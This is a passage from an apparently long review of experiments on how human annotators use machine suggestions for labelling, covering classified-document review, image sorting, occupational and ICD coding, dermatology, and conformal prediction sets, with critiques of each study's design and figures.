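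Correct suggestions made the experts better at telling classified from unclassified text, and wrong ones made them worse than they were without help. When the software wrongly labeled an unclassified excerpt classified, experts who overruled it took longer than usual, probably because they searched the text for something secret. When a machine-learning model wrongly labeled a classified excerpt unclassified, the experts' accuracy fell by 25% relative to their unassisted level. Stites and colleagues published only relative changes for security reasons.

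They attribute the 25% drop to explanations. The machine-learning model showed its wrong suggestion of "unclassified" with a score, a list of terms and highlighted words. A second, rule-based tool made the same wrong suggestion without showing rules or highlighting, and accuracy did not fall significantly. The experts may have taken the model's added details as evidence that it had examined the text properly. But the two tools also differed in how they worked and looked, and each expert saw only four classified excerpts with a wrong suggestion across both tools. Isolating the effect of explanations would require showing the same tool's suggestion with and without them.

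The second experiment was closer to real work and to a task with many labels. Seven experts read complete documents of 1 to 113 pages and had to name the level and category of classification. They used only the rule-based tool, which highlighted terms and linked them to rules in an interactive guide. On classified documents, correct suggestions doubled the experts' accuracy compared with working unassisted and cut the time for correct answers by 42%. Correct suggestions had saved no time in the first experiment, perhaps because the model's output was almost as long as the excerpt.

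Wrong suggestions did not noticeably reduce accuracy on full-length documents, but this is weak evidence that they are harmless there. Accuracy rose by an estimated 14%, with a 95% confidence interval from −85% to +113%. The interval is wide because seven people each saw at most two classified documents with a wrong suggestion. Stites and colleagues ran no significance tests on these results.

The experiments also differed in more than document length. The second left out the machine-learning model, which had caused the clear drop in the first, and added the interactive guide, which may have helped experts find errors. The documents with wrong suggestions also differed from those with right ones, because the suggestions came from a working model. Still, experts who accepted a wrong "unclassified" suggestion were more confident than those who correctly overruled it, so a procedure that sends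 only low-confidence decisions to a second reader would tend to miss these errors.

### Noisy photographs in 16 categories

Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, reached the most favourable conclusion about reliance. They had 132 crowd workers sort 256 distorted photographs of everyday things, such as bears, clocks and trucks, into 16 categories. The suggestions appeared at the same time as the photograph, on a grid of all 16 categories, with darker shades of green showing higher confidence. Each worker had one of three image models, which were less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate. Suggestions were on for 48 photographs and then off for 16, and this pattern repeated until the end.

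People did better with suggestions from any of the three models. With the weakest one, they also did better than the model, so they cannot simply have been copying it. To measure how well people used the suggestions, Tejeda Lemus and colleagues calculated the accuracy they would reach if they were right whenever either the person or the model was right. If each is right on 70 of 100 photographs, and both are right on 55, this limit is 85. No real person could reach it consistently, because they would always have to know which of the two to believe. People with suggestions came close to the limit with all three models, and the researchers call their reliance close to optimal.

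The benchmark is hard to reach only where the person and the model often disagree. On a nearly clear photograph, both are probably right, so almost any way of using the suggestions would come close to the limit. The test for automation bias is weak in a similar way. It compared assisted workers with someone who always accepts the model's first choice, and the workers' accuracy was close to that person's with the two better models. Workers who wrongly accept some suggestions and correct others can also match or beat the model, so the comparison rules out blind acceptance but not moderate overreliance.

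Tejeda Lemus and colleagues give three reasons for the good results. People are experts at recognising everyday objects and know when they are unsure. The workers had to rate their confidence with every answer, which may have made them think again. They also saw the right answer after every photograph, so they could learn when to trust the model. All the workers had these three advantages, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. In practice, annotators rarely get immediate feedback, because the right labels for their items are usually not yet known.

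### Experts with hundreds of labels

Lists of 16 or 21 categories fit on one screen, but occupational coders, who turn survey answers such as "nurse in a nursery" into standard codes for health research, use lists many times as long. In *OPERAS decision support system versus manual job coding* (2025), Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues tested suggestions with five French coders, who used one list of 497 occupations and another of 732 industries. For each job description, the OPERAS software suggested three codes from each list, with their estimated probabilities. Each coder coded 326 job descriptions with OPERAS and 326 others of similar difficulty without it.

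The median time per description fell from about 61 seconds to 38. The table gives average agreement (Cohen's kappa) on the most detailed codes. The gold standard is the codes that experts had assigned earlier by hand.

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation: coder and gold standard | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Occupation: pairs of coders | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Industry: coder and gold standard | 0.46 | 0.51 |
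| Industry: pairs of coders | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Agreement with the gold standard rose for all five coders on both lists, which is good evidence that the suggestions helped, even with so few people. But on occupations, agreement between coders rose about twice as much as agreement with the gold standard. Coders who see the same three suggestions are likely to choose the same code whether or not it is right, so the rise in agreement between them overstates the gain in accuracy.

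Langezaal and colleagues argue that wrong suggestions did not influence the coders' final choices, because the coders changed between 34% and 57% of the codes, depending on the coder and the list. Those figures show that the coders were not passive, but not how many wrong codes they kept or how many right ones they replaced. In earlier tests, OPERAS's first choice of industry code was right 79% of the time, yet the coders changed at least 44% of its industry codes. The descriptions in this experiment may have been harder to code, or the coders may have been too sceptical. All five were using such software for the first time, and they checked every suggestion, regardless of OPERAS's confidence in it. They may check less as they get used to the software, which would save time but let more errors through.

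Diagnosing skin conditions from photographs is another task with a long list and one main answer. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* describes two experiments with the image model PanDerm. In the first, 41 clinicians sorted skin lesions into seven classes. Their accuracy rose from 69% to 80% with PanDerm's suggestions, while PanDerm alone reached 81%. In the second, 37 doctors and other health workers chose among 128 conditions, and dermatologists graded their main diagnosis from 1 to 4. The average grade rose from 2.83 to 3.08 with suggestions, while PanDerm alone scored 3.6. The suggestions therefore closed nearly all of the gap between the clinicians and the model with seven classes, but only about a third of it with 128 conditions.

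This is underreliance, and it lowered accuracy by more than overreliance could have raised it. Dermatology trainees and specialists changed their diagnosis in only 12.9% of cases, while general practitioners and others without dermatology training did so in 28.6% and improved more. The length of the list may have contributed, since people find it hard to judge a suggested disease they have rarely seen. The two experiments also differed in their participants and kinds of photograph, so they don't isolate the effect of list length.

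Trainee doctors in another skin study made both kinds of error. *Augmenting the accuracy of trainee doctors in diagnosing skin lesions* reports that their accuracy over 144 cases rose from 46.5% to 58.3% after they saw an algorithm's three most likely diagnoses. The algorithm alone scored 53.5%. The trainees changed 41 diagnoses, 29 to a right answer and 12 to a wrong one. Their total of right answers rose by only 17, from 67 to 84, so all 12 wrong changes must have replaced right answers. The suggestions helped overall because the trainees corrected 38% of their 77 wrong answers and gave up only 18% of their 67 right ones.

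### Why the findings differ

Studies disagree about overreliance partly because they use different measures. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues looked at total accuracy, and by that measure the trainee doctors also did well, since they outscored the algorithm. But nearly a third of the trainees' revisions made their answers worse. Similarly, the accuracy of Desmond and colleagues' two assisted groups seems to support their conclusion, but the rate at which workers accepted wrong suggestions casts doubt on it.

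Rejecting a wrong suggestion helps less when there are many possible answers. An expert who rejects a wrong "unclassified" verdict is left with the right answer, while a coder who rejects a wrong occupation still has to find the right one among 496 others. A shortlist that contains the right label makes this easier, which is probably why even the weak model in the customer-request experiment was useful. Shortlists are much less useful to people who can't tell the entries apart.

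Some suggestions are also harder to check than others, and this depends partly on who is checking. Anyone can look at a photograph again and see that it shows a dog, or reread a one-sentence inquiry. But a trainee who cannot identify a skin lesion has little basis for rejecting a plausible diagnosis, and nobody can quickly confirm that a 100-page document contains nothing secret. Wrong suggestions should therefore do most harm where checking is hardest, which is often where people most need suggestions. This hypothesis fits the results, but no experiment here varied the difficulty of checking while keeping everything else the same.

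### Suggestions from language models

None of these experiments used a general-purpose language model. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested suggestions from GPT-4, but its labels were subjective and several could apply to one text. Results from older models may not apply to language models, which can suggest labels from a list they were never trained on and write a fluent reason for each one.

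In *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues (2026) used this ability to replace the thousands of expert-coded examples that a system like OPERAS needs. Their system, OPERAG, searches the official index of occupations for relevant entries and gives them to a language model, which chooses a code. On 36,062 real job descriptions, it matched the experts' most detailed code 42.6% of the time. Human coders agree with one another 51% to 56% of the time, so some of OPERAG's apparent errors are probably codes that another expert would have chosen.

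The paper warns that a language model's plausible reasoning could persuade an expert to accept a wrong code, but it reports no test with coders. The 42.6% result is close to the accuracy of the weak model in the customer-request experiment. That model still helped people, but its mistakes were often easy to see and it gave no reasons for them. A coder who reads a convincing argument for a wrong occupation may be more like the document experts, who did worst when a wrong verdict came with supporting detail.

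A model's published accuracy is also a poor guide to its accuracy on new data. The 2026 paper notes that earlier occupational coding tools scored between 46% and 79% on data like their training examples, but three of them scored only 17% to 26% on job descriptions from other sources. Before using such a tool, an organisation should test it on a sample of its own records to measure how often the first suggestion is right and how often the shortlist includes the right code.

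## Shortlists that grow when the model is unsure

A fixed-length shortlist, such as the five labels in the customer-request experiment, is longer than necessary when the model is nearly certain and may be too short when it is less certain. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that varies the length from item to item so that the list, called a prediction set, includes the right label as often as the designer chooses, such as 90% of the time.

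In experiments, people were more accurate with prediction sets than with fixed shortlists when the sets averaged about two labels. Results were mixed when the sets contained dozens of labels. Participants had to choose exactly one label per item, so the findings apply most directly to multi-class tasks.

### How to build a prediction set

The method works with any trained model that gives each label a score, such as a probability. It also needs a calibration set, a group of held-out items whose right labels are known. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe the standard procedure:

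1. For each calibration item, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right label. A high score means that the model did badly on that item.
2. Choose the share of items, 1 − α, on which the set should contain the right label. Sort the n scores from low to high and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
3. For a new item, include every label for which 1 minus the model's probability is no higher than the threshold.

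Suppose the target is 80% and ten calibration items have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95. The position is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, which rounds up to 9, so the threshold is the ninth score, 0.80. The set therefore includes every label that the model gives a probability of at least 20%.

| New inquiry | Model's probabilities | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| A | Billing 92%, roaming 5%, others 3% | Billing |
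| B | Roaming 40%, billing 31%, network 22%, others 7% | Roaming, billing, network |
| C | No label above 15% | Empty |

An empty set gives the annotator no help, so the designer has to decide what to show instead, such as the full list.

The "+ 1" in the formula corrects for the small calibration set. If the new item comes from the same source as the calibration items, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 11 places: below all ten calibration scores, between two of them, or above them all. Nine of those places are below the threshold, so the set contains the right label 9/11, or about 82%, of the time. Without the correction, the designer would have used the eighth score as the threshold, and coverage would have been only 8/11, or about 73%.

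In general, the guarantee is:

**P(the set contains the right label) ≥ 1 − α**

It holds however inaccurate the model is, because a worse model produces higher calibration scores and therefore longer sets.

### What the guarantee does not cover

The guarantee holds on average over many items and many possible calibration sets. The coverage a designer gets typically differs from that average by about 11 percentage points with ten calibration items and about 1.3 points with 1,000.

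The guarantee also does not apply to any single item. An empty set never contains the right label, and sets for hard items may miss it more often than sets for easy ones. Participants in Cresswell and colleagues' study saw a message giving a 92% probability that the answer was one of the labels shown. That figure was about right across all the items, but it could be far too high for an individual item.

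Coverage can also be poor for rare labels. If a disease appears in 1% of records, every set for those records could leave it out while overall coverage stayed above 95%. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) examined this problem with a simulated expert who always recognises the right label when the set includes it. This expert's accuracy on each label equals the coverage for that label, so average coverage can be high even when the expert would nearly always get some labels wrong.

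The guarantee fails if new items differ systematically from the calibration items. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, set a coverage target of 95% and got 96% on ordinary photographs. When they distorted the photographs to look as if seen through thick glass, coverage fell to 72%.

### Prediction sets against three fixed labels

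Cresswell and colleagues compared prediction sets with fixed shortlists in a randomised trial with 450 paid participants. Each person did one of three tasks: recognising an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in an online comment, or saying what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. For each task, one group had no help, another saw the model's three most likely labels, and a third saw a prediction set. Participants could always choose a label the model had not suggested, and they learned the right answer after each item.

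The researchers set the coverage target so that prediction sets would contain the right label about as often as the fixed shortlists did. The last three rows of the table give the difference in accuracy between groups in standard deviations of individual participants' scores (Cohen's d).

| | Photographs | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of labels | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Model's first choice right | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |
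| Right label among the top three | 95.0% | 94.4% | 98.3% |
| Right label in the prediction set | 94.1% | 91.8% | 98.2% |
| Average size of the prediction set | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Top three compared with no help | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Prediction set compared with no help | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Prediction set compared with top three | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

(The paper's main text gives ten labels for the names task, but its appendix lists 20.)

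Participants were more accurate with prediction sets than with fixed shortlists on all three tasks, even though the sets contained the right label slightly less often. On emotions, accuracy was 59.1% with prediction sets and 55.4% with the top three labels. The effect sizes imply that unassisted participants scored roughly 50%, if their scores varied about as much as the other groups' did. All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the top three labels and no help on photographs. Prediction sets did not consistently save time.

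Prediction sets may have helped because they were shorter, because their length showed how sure the model was, or both. A follow-up supports the first explanation. It used the same emotion model and coverage target but a less efficient method of building sets. The average size rose from 2.49 to 2.77 labels, and accuracy fell to 56.9%. Sets of the same size were about equally useful under both methods, but the less efficient one produced fewer single-label sets, with which people were most accurate.

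Choosing the right label remained difficult even when the sets were short. Participants with prediction sets got about 41% of the emotions wrong, but only about 8% of the sets lacked the right emotion, so the right answer was among the suggestions in at least four-fifths of their mistakes. They would have scored higher by always accepting the model's first choice, which was right 67.2% of the time. Always accepting the first choice would also have been better for names. People with prediction sets outperformed the model only on photographs, where even people without help did so.

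The researchers also simplified the data for the emotion task. GoEmotions, the collection of comments they used, allows several emotions per comment, but they kept only comments with one label and made participants choose one. In one example from the paper, a commenter agrees with someone and hopes they are all right. The prediction set contained admiration, approval and optimism, and only optimism counted as correct. In a multi-label task, an annotator could reasonably have chosen approval as well.

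### Prediction sets from a list of 1,000 labels

Zhang and colleagues used a much longer list, the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet photograph collection. They split 600 participants into four equal groups, which saw no predictions, the model's top label, its top ten labels or a prediction set. Each person labelled four ordinary photographs and twelve that the researchers had distorted with blur, snow or frost. Everyone could search the full list.

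| | People alone | Model alone | With top label | With top ten | With prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 53% | 73% | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| Distorted photographs | 38% | 52% | 59% | 59% | 63% |

All three displays helped a great deal. On ordinary photographs, prediction sets did slightly worse than the fixed displays. This differs from Cresswell and colleagues' result, possibly because the sets were longer. Zhang and colleagues deliberately included many photographs with large sets, and their sets for ordinary photographs averaged about 20 labels, twice as many as the top-ten list. Cresswell and colleagues' sets were shorter than the fixed shortlists. Both results fit the idea that people do better with fewer labels to compare, provided the right one is among them. Length may not be the only reason for the difference, because the fixed displays also showed the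 model's confidence in each label and the prediction sets did not.

The advantage on distorted photographs came from those that were hard for the model. The researchers split these photographs by prediction set size, which averaged 30 labels in one group and 91 in the other.

| Display | Sets of about 30: right label shown | Sets of about 30: people's accuracy | Sets of about 91: right label shown | Sets of about 91: people's accuracy |
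|---|---|---|---|---|
| No predictions | – | 23.6% | – | 52.2% |
| Top label | 0% | 16.9% | 10% | 40.9% |
| Top ten | 60% | 36.3% | 20% | 30.1% |
| Prediction set | 90% | 45.1% | 90% | 51.1% |

This is direct evidence of overreliance, because unassisted people labelled the same photographs. Where every top label was wrong, people who saw it scored about 7 points lower than unassisted people. The largest loss, 22 points, came from the top-ten list in the last column, which contained the right label for only a fifth of the photographs. A list of ten plausible labels may discourage searching more than a single label does. A quarter of the top-ten group took all their answers for distorted photographs from the labels they were shown, compared with 3% of the top-label group.

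Prediction sets avoided these losses because they grew long enough to include the right label. But a set of 91 labels was no better than no predictions, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that withholding predictions might be better in such cases.

The choice of photographs also favoured prediction sets. The sets contained the right label for about 80% of all the photographs that the researchers distorted in these ways, but for 95% of the 40 distorted photographs in the experiment. The top-ten list contained the right label for about 70% in both cases. Nearly half the prediction-set group took all their answers for distorted photographs from the sets, so the group would probably have made more mistakes if the sets had contained the right label less often.

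### Forbidding answers outside the set

In both experiments, people could reject the whole set. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, propose requiring them to choose from it. They argue that people who can choose a label outside the set have to judge when the model is wrong, and often judge badly. If people must choose from the set, the designer can balance two risks by adjusting the coverage target. A higher target makes the set less likely to omit the right label, but it also makes the sets longer and the choice harder.

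The researchers tested the idea only on simulated experts, with no real people using the system. They built the simulation from records of which labels people confuse when working alone, and assumed that removing a label does not change people's relative preferences among the rest. For example, if people shown a cat answer "cat" 60% of the time, "dog" 30% and "fox" 10%, removing "dog" raises the share of right answers to 60/70, or 86%. On photographs with ten possible labels, restricting the choice to a shortlist raised the simulated expert's accuracy from 94.7% to about 99%, while the models alone scored between 92.8% and 96.4%.

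In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) had 2,751 people label noisy photographs using 16 everyday categories. One version of the system let people choose only from the model's shortlist. The other added an "Other" option that led to the remaining labels. People were more accurate with the strict version at every useful coverage target. Unassisted people were 76.0% accurate, and the model alone was 84.8% accurate.

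De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, explain the result by comparing two counts from the version with the "Other" option. People found a right label that was missing from the set less often than they failed to choose one that was in it. However, as De Toni and colleagues describe it, the second count includes people who chose a wrong label from within the set, which the strict version would not prevent. A fair comparison would set the right answers people gained by leaving the set against those they lost by leaving it.

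In the strict version, people are always wrong when the set lacks the right label. Suppose the set contains the right label for 95 of 100 items. Working alone, a person would label 74 of those 95 correctly and 2 of the other 5. With restricted choice, she labels 85 of the 95 correctly and none of the other 5. Her total rises from 76 to 85, but the restriction makes her mislabel two items she would have labeled correctly alone.

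*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) shows how to estimate this harm before anyone uses the system. The designer collects unassisted answers and counts how often a person was right but the set would have left out the right label. The estimate assumes that anyone who would choose the right label from a longer set would also choose it from a shorter set that still contains it. The designer can then adjust the threshold to keep the harm below a chosen limit. On the noisy photographs, every system that removed any labels did some harm, and the most accurate settings exceeded a limit of 1%. Most of these accuracy figures came from simulated people, but real answers collected with one of the models showed the same trade-off between accuracy and harm.

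Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how serious the mistakes are. A few forced errors may be acceptable when sorting photographs, but a medical coder who can see that the right code is missing would have to enter a wrong one, and nobody could tell from the data that the choice was forced. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues accept that experts should be able to switch off such a system in extreme circumstances.

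### Sets that leave out confusing labels

Conformal prediction adds labels to a set from most to least likely. De Toni and colleagues show that this order is not always best for people choosing from the set, because some labels are easier to confuse than others.

In the paper's example, the probabilities of labels A, B and C are 40%, 35% and 25%. The expert never confuses B with C. When B or C is right and A is also on the list, she chooses A 40% of the time. When A is right, she picks at random from the labels shown.

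| Labels shown | Right label included | Expert's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% |
| A and B | 75% | 41% |
| A, B and C | 100% | 49% |
| B and C | 60% | 60% |

The best set leaves out A, the most probable label. It contains the right answer less often than the full list does, but the expert always recognises the right answer when the set includes it. Conformal prediction could never produce this set because it would have to include A before B or C.

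With many labels, checking every possible set takes too long. De Toni and colleagues prove that no fast method can reliably find the best set unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. They propose a greedy method that starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the label that most improves the expert's estimated accuracy. It does this first with only the most probable label available, then with the top two, and so on, and keeps the best set it finds. The accuracy estimate combines the model's probabilities with a table of how often people confuse each pair of labels.

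On noisy photographs, a simulated expert scored 77.1% alone, 91.9% with the best conformal sets and 92.5% with greedy ones. With the heaviest noise, the scores were 60.3%, 86.0% and 87.4%. The greedy method's gains over conformal sets are small, and the test favoured it because the simulated expert's mistakes followed the same formula the method used to predict them. Real annotators may be less predictable. The method also needs enough unassisted answers to estimate how often people confuse one label with another, which is difficult for rare labels. Its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of labels, so going from 16 labels to 1,000 multiplies it by about 15 million.

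### When several labels apply

For a multi-label task, the designer first has to decide what the list should guarantee. A list with four of the five codes a discharge summary needs would fail under ordinary coverage, just as a list with none would. Requiring all the right codes would often make the lists very long.

An alternative is to limit the average share of right labels that the list misses, which is 1/5 in this example. Conformal risk control, a generalisation of conformal prediction that Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez use to limit harm, can do this because the share can only fall as the list grows. The designer lowers the probability a label needs for inclusion until the calibration records satisfy:

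**(n × average share missed + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α**

With 99 calibration records and a limit of 10%, the shortlists for those records must miss, on average, no more than about 9.1% of each record's right labels. Shortlists for new records from the same source will then miss at most 10% on average. A few shortlists could still miss half of a record's right labels if most missed none.

This guarantee covers the list's recall but not its precision, so it doesn't limit the number of false suggestions. It also doesn't guarantee the annotator's recall, since she may reject correct labels or fail to add missing ones. If she can't add labels from outside the list, every correct label missing from the list becomes an omission. The list's length is also harder to interpret than in a multi-class task, where a long list means the model is unsure. In a multi-label task, it may just mean that the patient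 has many conditions.

None of the human experiments described above tested such lists. *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) includes a more recent user study of sets that can replace several specific labels with a broader category, but each item again had one right label. The annotators were the paper's authors, and they recorded which kind of set they preferred, not how accurately they could label with it. These studies therefore don't show whether a guaranteed list would help multi-label annotators find more of the right labels or encourage them to stop looking at the end of it.

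## Assigning several labels to one text

In experiments where one text could need several labels, suggestions mostly raised accuracy, but people given pre-filled labels missed more of the labels the software had not suggested. The groups were small, ranging from 8 medical coders to 66 law students, so many of the figures are uncertain.

### Shortlists for phrases in medical notes

Levy and colleagues tested shortlists and pre-filled labels in two stages with the same 18 people. They call the participants clinicians, although 14 were third- or fourth-year medical students and four had graduated. Participants marked every phrase in a note that named a medical concept and linked each phrase to one of more than 400,000 labels. In the paper's example, "Pt given carbo ia for her TNBC", they would have to label the patient, the drug carboplatin, the injection into an artery and the triple-negative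 breast cancer.

In the first stage, three groups labelled the same excerpts, which had 335 labels in the gold standard. Five people had to search the vocabulary for every label. Six saw a shortlist of ten labels whenever they highlighted a phrase. Seven saw the same shortlists, but the researchers had removed the right label for a quarter of the phrases that did not match a vocabulary entry word for word. This group could still find the removed labels by searching.

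| | No shortlist (5 people) | Shortlist (6 people) | Shortlist with labels removed (7 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, all phrases | 76% | 80% | 76% |
| Recall, phrases where the model itself missed the right label | 52% | 49% | 48% |
| Searched further on those phrases | – | 85% | 82% |
| Recall, phrases whose label the researchers removed for the last group | 76% | 76% | 53% |
| Searched further on those phrases | – | 15% | 73% |

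The ordinary shortlist halved the median time to find a label, from six seconds to three. Recall rose from 76% to 80%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Where the model itself failed, most people noticed and searched for labels, and their recall was close to that of the group without a shortlist.

People searched on 73% of the phrases whose correct label the researchers had removed from the shortlist, compared with 82% of the phrases where the model failed by itself, and their recall was 53% instead of 76%. This is overreliance in the strict sense, because people without a shortlist did well on the same phrases. Most of the loss came from not searching, since people could not find the right label without a search. If those who did search had been as successful as the other groups, recall would have been 0.73 × 76%, or about 55%. Some participants labelled "echo" as ultrasonography,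 which was on the list, instead of searching for echocardiogram. Others decided that the vocabulary had no label for the phrase.

Levy and colleagues think participants had learned which phrases the model could handle and checked its suggestions less carefully for those phrases. The shortlists for these phrases may also have looked more convincing because they still included labels close in meaning to the missing one. Under either explanation, a shortlist does the most harm when a usually reliable model fails on an ordinary phrase. Real models don't omit labels at random, so the experiment shows how people respond to such failures but not how common they are.

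### Pre-filled labels and overlooked phrases

In the second stage, participants labelled three more notes, with 449 phrases in the gold standard. Everyone now had the ten-label shortlist, and most also saw pre-filled labels. The pre-filled labels covered 76% of the phrases, and 85% of these labels were right.

The groups were even smaller than before. Three people had no pre-filled labels, four had the standard version, five also saw a flag for high or low confidence, and five saw additional boxes around phrases that needed no label. These numbers add up to 17, although the paper says all 18 people took part. The table gives figures for the median participant, except for the acceptance of correct labels.

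| | Without pre-filled labels (3 people) | With pre-filled labels (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Software pre-filled the right label | 86% labelled correctly | over 99% accepted |
| Software pre-filled a wrong label | – | 17% accepted unchanged |
| Software pre-filled nothing | 74% of phrases marked | 58% of phrases marked |

The share of wrong labels that people accepted ranged from 8% to 58%. The person who accepted 58% had been more accurate than average for their group in the first stage, and the one who accepted 8% had found fewer labels than average, so skill at the task did not keep people from accepting wrong labels. Many of the mistakes looked like snap judgements based on a label's name. For example, ten people accepted the label "persistence" for a patient with a persistent cough, although the vocabulary defines it as mental perseverance and the definition was available with one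 click.

The five people who saw unnecessary boxes kept a third of them on average. Some kept a box around the word "sister", which is not a medical concept. Nobody in the other groups marked that word, so the suggestion must have caused the mistake.

Among phrases the software had left unlabeled, people working with pre-filled labels missed 42%, compared with 26% for people working without them. Only three people worked without them, so this comparison is weak evidence, but Levy and colleagues also compared each person's results with their own from the first stage, when nobody had pre-filled labels. The share of phrases of this kind that people marked fell by 12% on average among those who now had pre-filled labels and rose by 4% among the three who did not. Only one person with pre-filled labels improved.

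The loss was largest for terms of several words. People with pre-filled labels marked 31% of the multi-word terms that the software had left blank, compared with 64% for people without them. All three people without pre-filled labels marked "decompensated CHF", a worsening form of heart failure, but only half of those with pre-filled labels did. The software may already have put a box around "CHF", so that the phrase looked finished. If so, the effect comes partly from having to mark phrases and could be smaller for hospital coders, who only list the codes that apply. Screen recordings suggest another cause. Some fast participants dealt with all the boxes first, often in less than a second each, and only then scanned the rest of the note.

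The participants did not notice that they were missing more phrases. In the exit survey, everyone said that pre-filled labels made it easier to label the remaining phrases. One person who reported double-checking for unlabelled parts had marked 63% of such phrases in the first stage and 37% in the second.

The confidence flags had no visible effect. Labels flagged as high-confidence were right 90% of the time and those flagged as low-confidence 70% of the time, but participants said they paid little attention to the flags. Even if everyone had noticed them, the flags could not have helped participants find phrases without a label, because they appeared only on labels.

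Total recall was still slightly higher with pre-filled labels because, by a rough calculation, the gain applied to more labels than the loss. Correct pre-filled labels covered about 65% of the gold standard (0.76 × 0.85), and recall on these was about 13 points higher. The software left another 24% blank, and recall on those labels was about 16 points lower.

**0.65 × 13 − 0.24 × 16 ≈ 8 − 4 = +4 points**

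The estimate leaves out phrases with wrong pre-filled labels and counts every marked phrase as correctly labelled. The balance of gains and losses also depends on the model. If the software had pre-filled half of the labels correctly and left the other half blank, the same gains and losses would have lowered recall by about 1.5 points. Levy and colleagues reported in 2021 that existing systems could extract only about half of the concepts in a note fully correctly. Newer models may leave fewer blanks, but people might also search less carefully for those that remain.

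### Diagnosis codes in Scandinavia and Taiwan

Hospital coders assign codes to a whole record instead of marking phrases. Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, tested the tool Easy-ICD with 15 coders from Norway and Sweden, most of whom had more than five years of experience. Each coder coded 20 Swedish discharge summaries from a gastroenterology department. For each summary, the tool suggested five codes from a language model trained on earlier records and two from a separate set of matching rules. The two lists could overlap, so coders saw five to seven different codes. The tool covered 415 codes for digestive diseases, a small part of the full catalogue.

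The first ten notes had about 300 words each, and the last ten were about half that length. Nine coders received suggestions only for the short notes, and six received them only for the long ones.

| | Long notes | Short notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median time without suggestions | 270 s (9 coders) | 101.5 s (6 coders) |
| Median time with suggestions | 121.5 s (6 coders) | 119 s (9 coders) |
| Right answers without suggestions | 56 of 90 (62%) | 36 of 60 (60%) |
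| Right answers with suggestions | 40 of 60 (67%) | 63 of 90 (70%) |

Chomutare and colleagues report that suggestions cut the time for long notes by 46%. They calculated this figure by dividing a typical difference of 123 seconds by the unassisted median. The two medians in the table differ by more, 55%. Time did not differ significantly on short notes.

The trial's published conclusion is that suggestions are most useful for long texts. But the six coders who had suggestions on the long notes were the faster group on both the long notes and the short ones, where only the other nine had suggestions. The six may simply have worked faster. Five of them were Swedish, compared with three of the other nine, and all the notes were in Swedish. If suggestions save the same proportion of time on notes of any length, then the ratio of the median times on long notes, 270/121.5 = 2.22, is the ratio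 of the groups' speeds multiplied by the speedup from the tool. The ratio on short notes, 119/101.5 = 1.17, is the ratio of the groups' speeds divided by that speedup. The tool would then have made coders √(2.22/1.17) ≈ 1.38 times as fast, saving about 27% of their time. We cannot tell from the trial whether this explanation or the published one is right.

Accuracy rose on both sets of notes, but neither increase was statistically significant. Across all the notes, coders gave 92 right answers out of 150 without suggestions and 103 out of 150 with them, a gain of 7 percentage points that could also be due to chance.

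In a preprint of the trial, Chomutare and colleagues present the same results as recall, which rose from 0.62 to 0.67 on long notes and from 0.60 to 0.70 on short ones. Precision stayed at 0.90 on long notes and rose from 0.90 to 1.00 on short ones. Coders could choose several codes, but the published counts contain only one right or wrong result per note. With this scoring, average recall weighted by how common each code is always equals accuracy, so it doesn't measure how many of a patient's codes the coder found. A coder who entered the expected diagnosis but missed a second one could still be scored as correct, so the trial provides almost no evidence about missed codes.

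An earlier experiment in Taiwan had nearly the opposite result. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System*, trained a model on records from one hospital and tested its suggestions with eight coders at another. The coders' median F1 rose from 0.832 without suggestions to 0.922 with them, a statistically significant increase. The median time per case hardly changed, from 5 minutes 39 seconds to 5 minutes 43 seconds.

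The model alone had an F1 of 0.715 for diagnoses on records from its own hospital, so it was probably less accurate than the coders it helped. It could still help them because its list of 20 codes contained 87% of the correct ones. Experienced coders could add the codes they had overlooked and ignore the rest. The assisted coders probably outperformed the model as well, but Chen and colleagues did not publish its score on the notes that the coders worked on.

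Six of the eight coders scored higher with suggestions. The coder with the lowest unassisted score improved most, from 0.652 to 0.892, while the coder with the highest fell from 0.980 to 0.951. This could mean that suggestions help weaker coders more, but people with unusually low or high scores also tend to score closer to the average the next time, even without suggestions.

The improvement is difficult to interpret because every coder first worked on ten cases without suggestions and later on five different cases with them. The later cases may have been easier, and the coders may have learned from the earlier ones. A comparison group that worked on both sets without suggestions would have revealed either effect, but the study had none. A single coder set the gold standard, as in the Scandinavian trial, but could discuss difficult cases with a colleague. Chen and colleagues report only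 F1 for the coders, so it is unclear whether the coders omitted fewer codes, added fewer wrong ones, or both.

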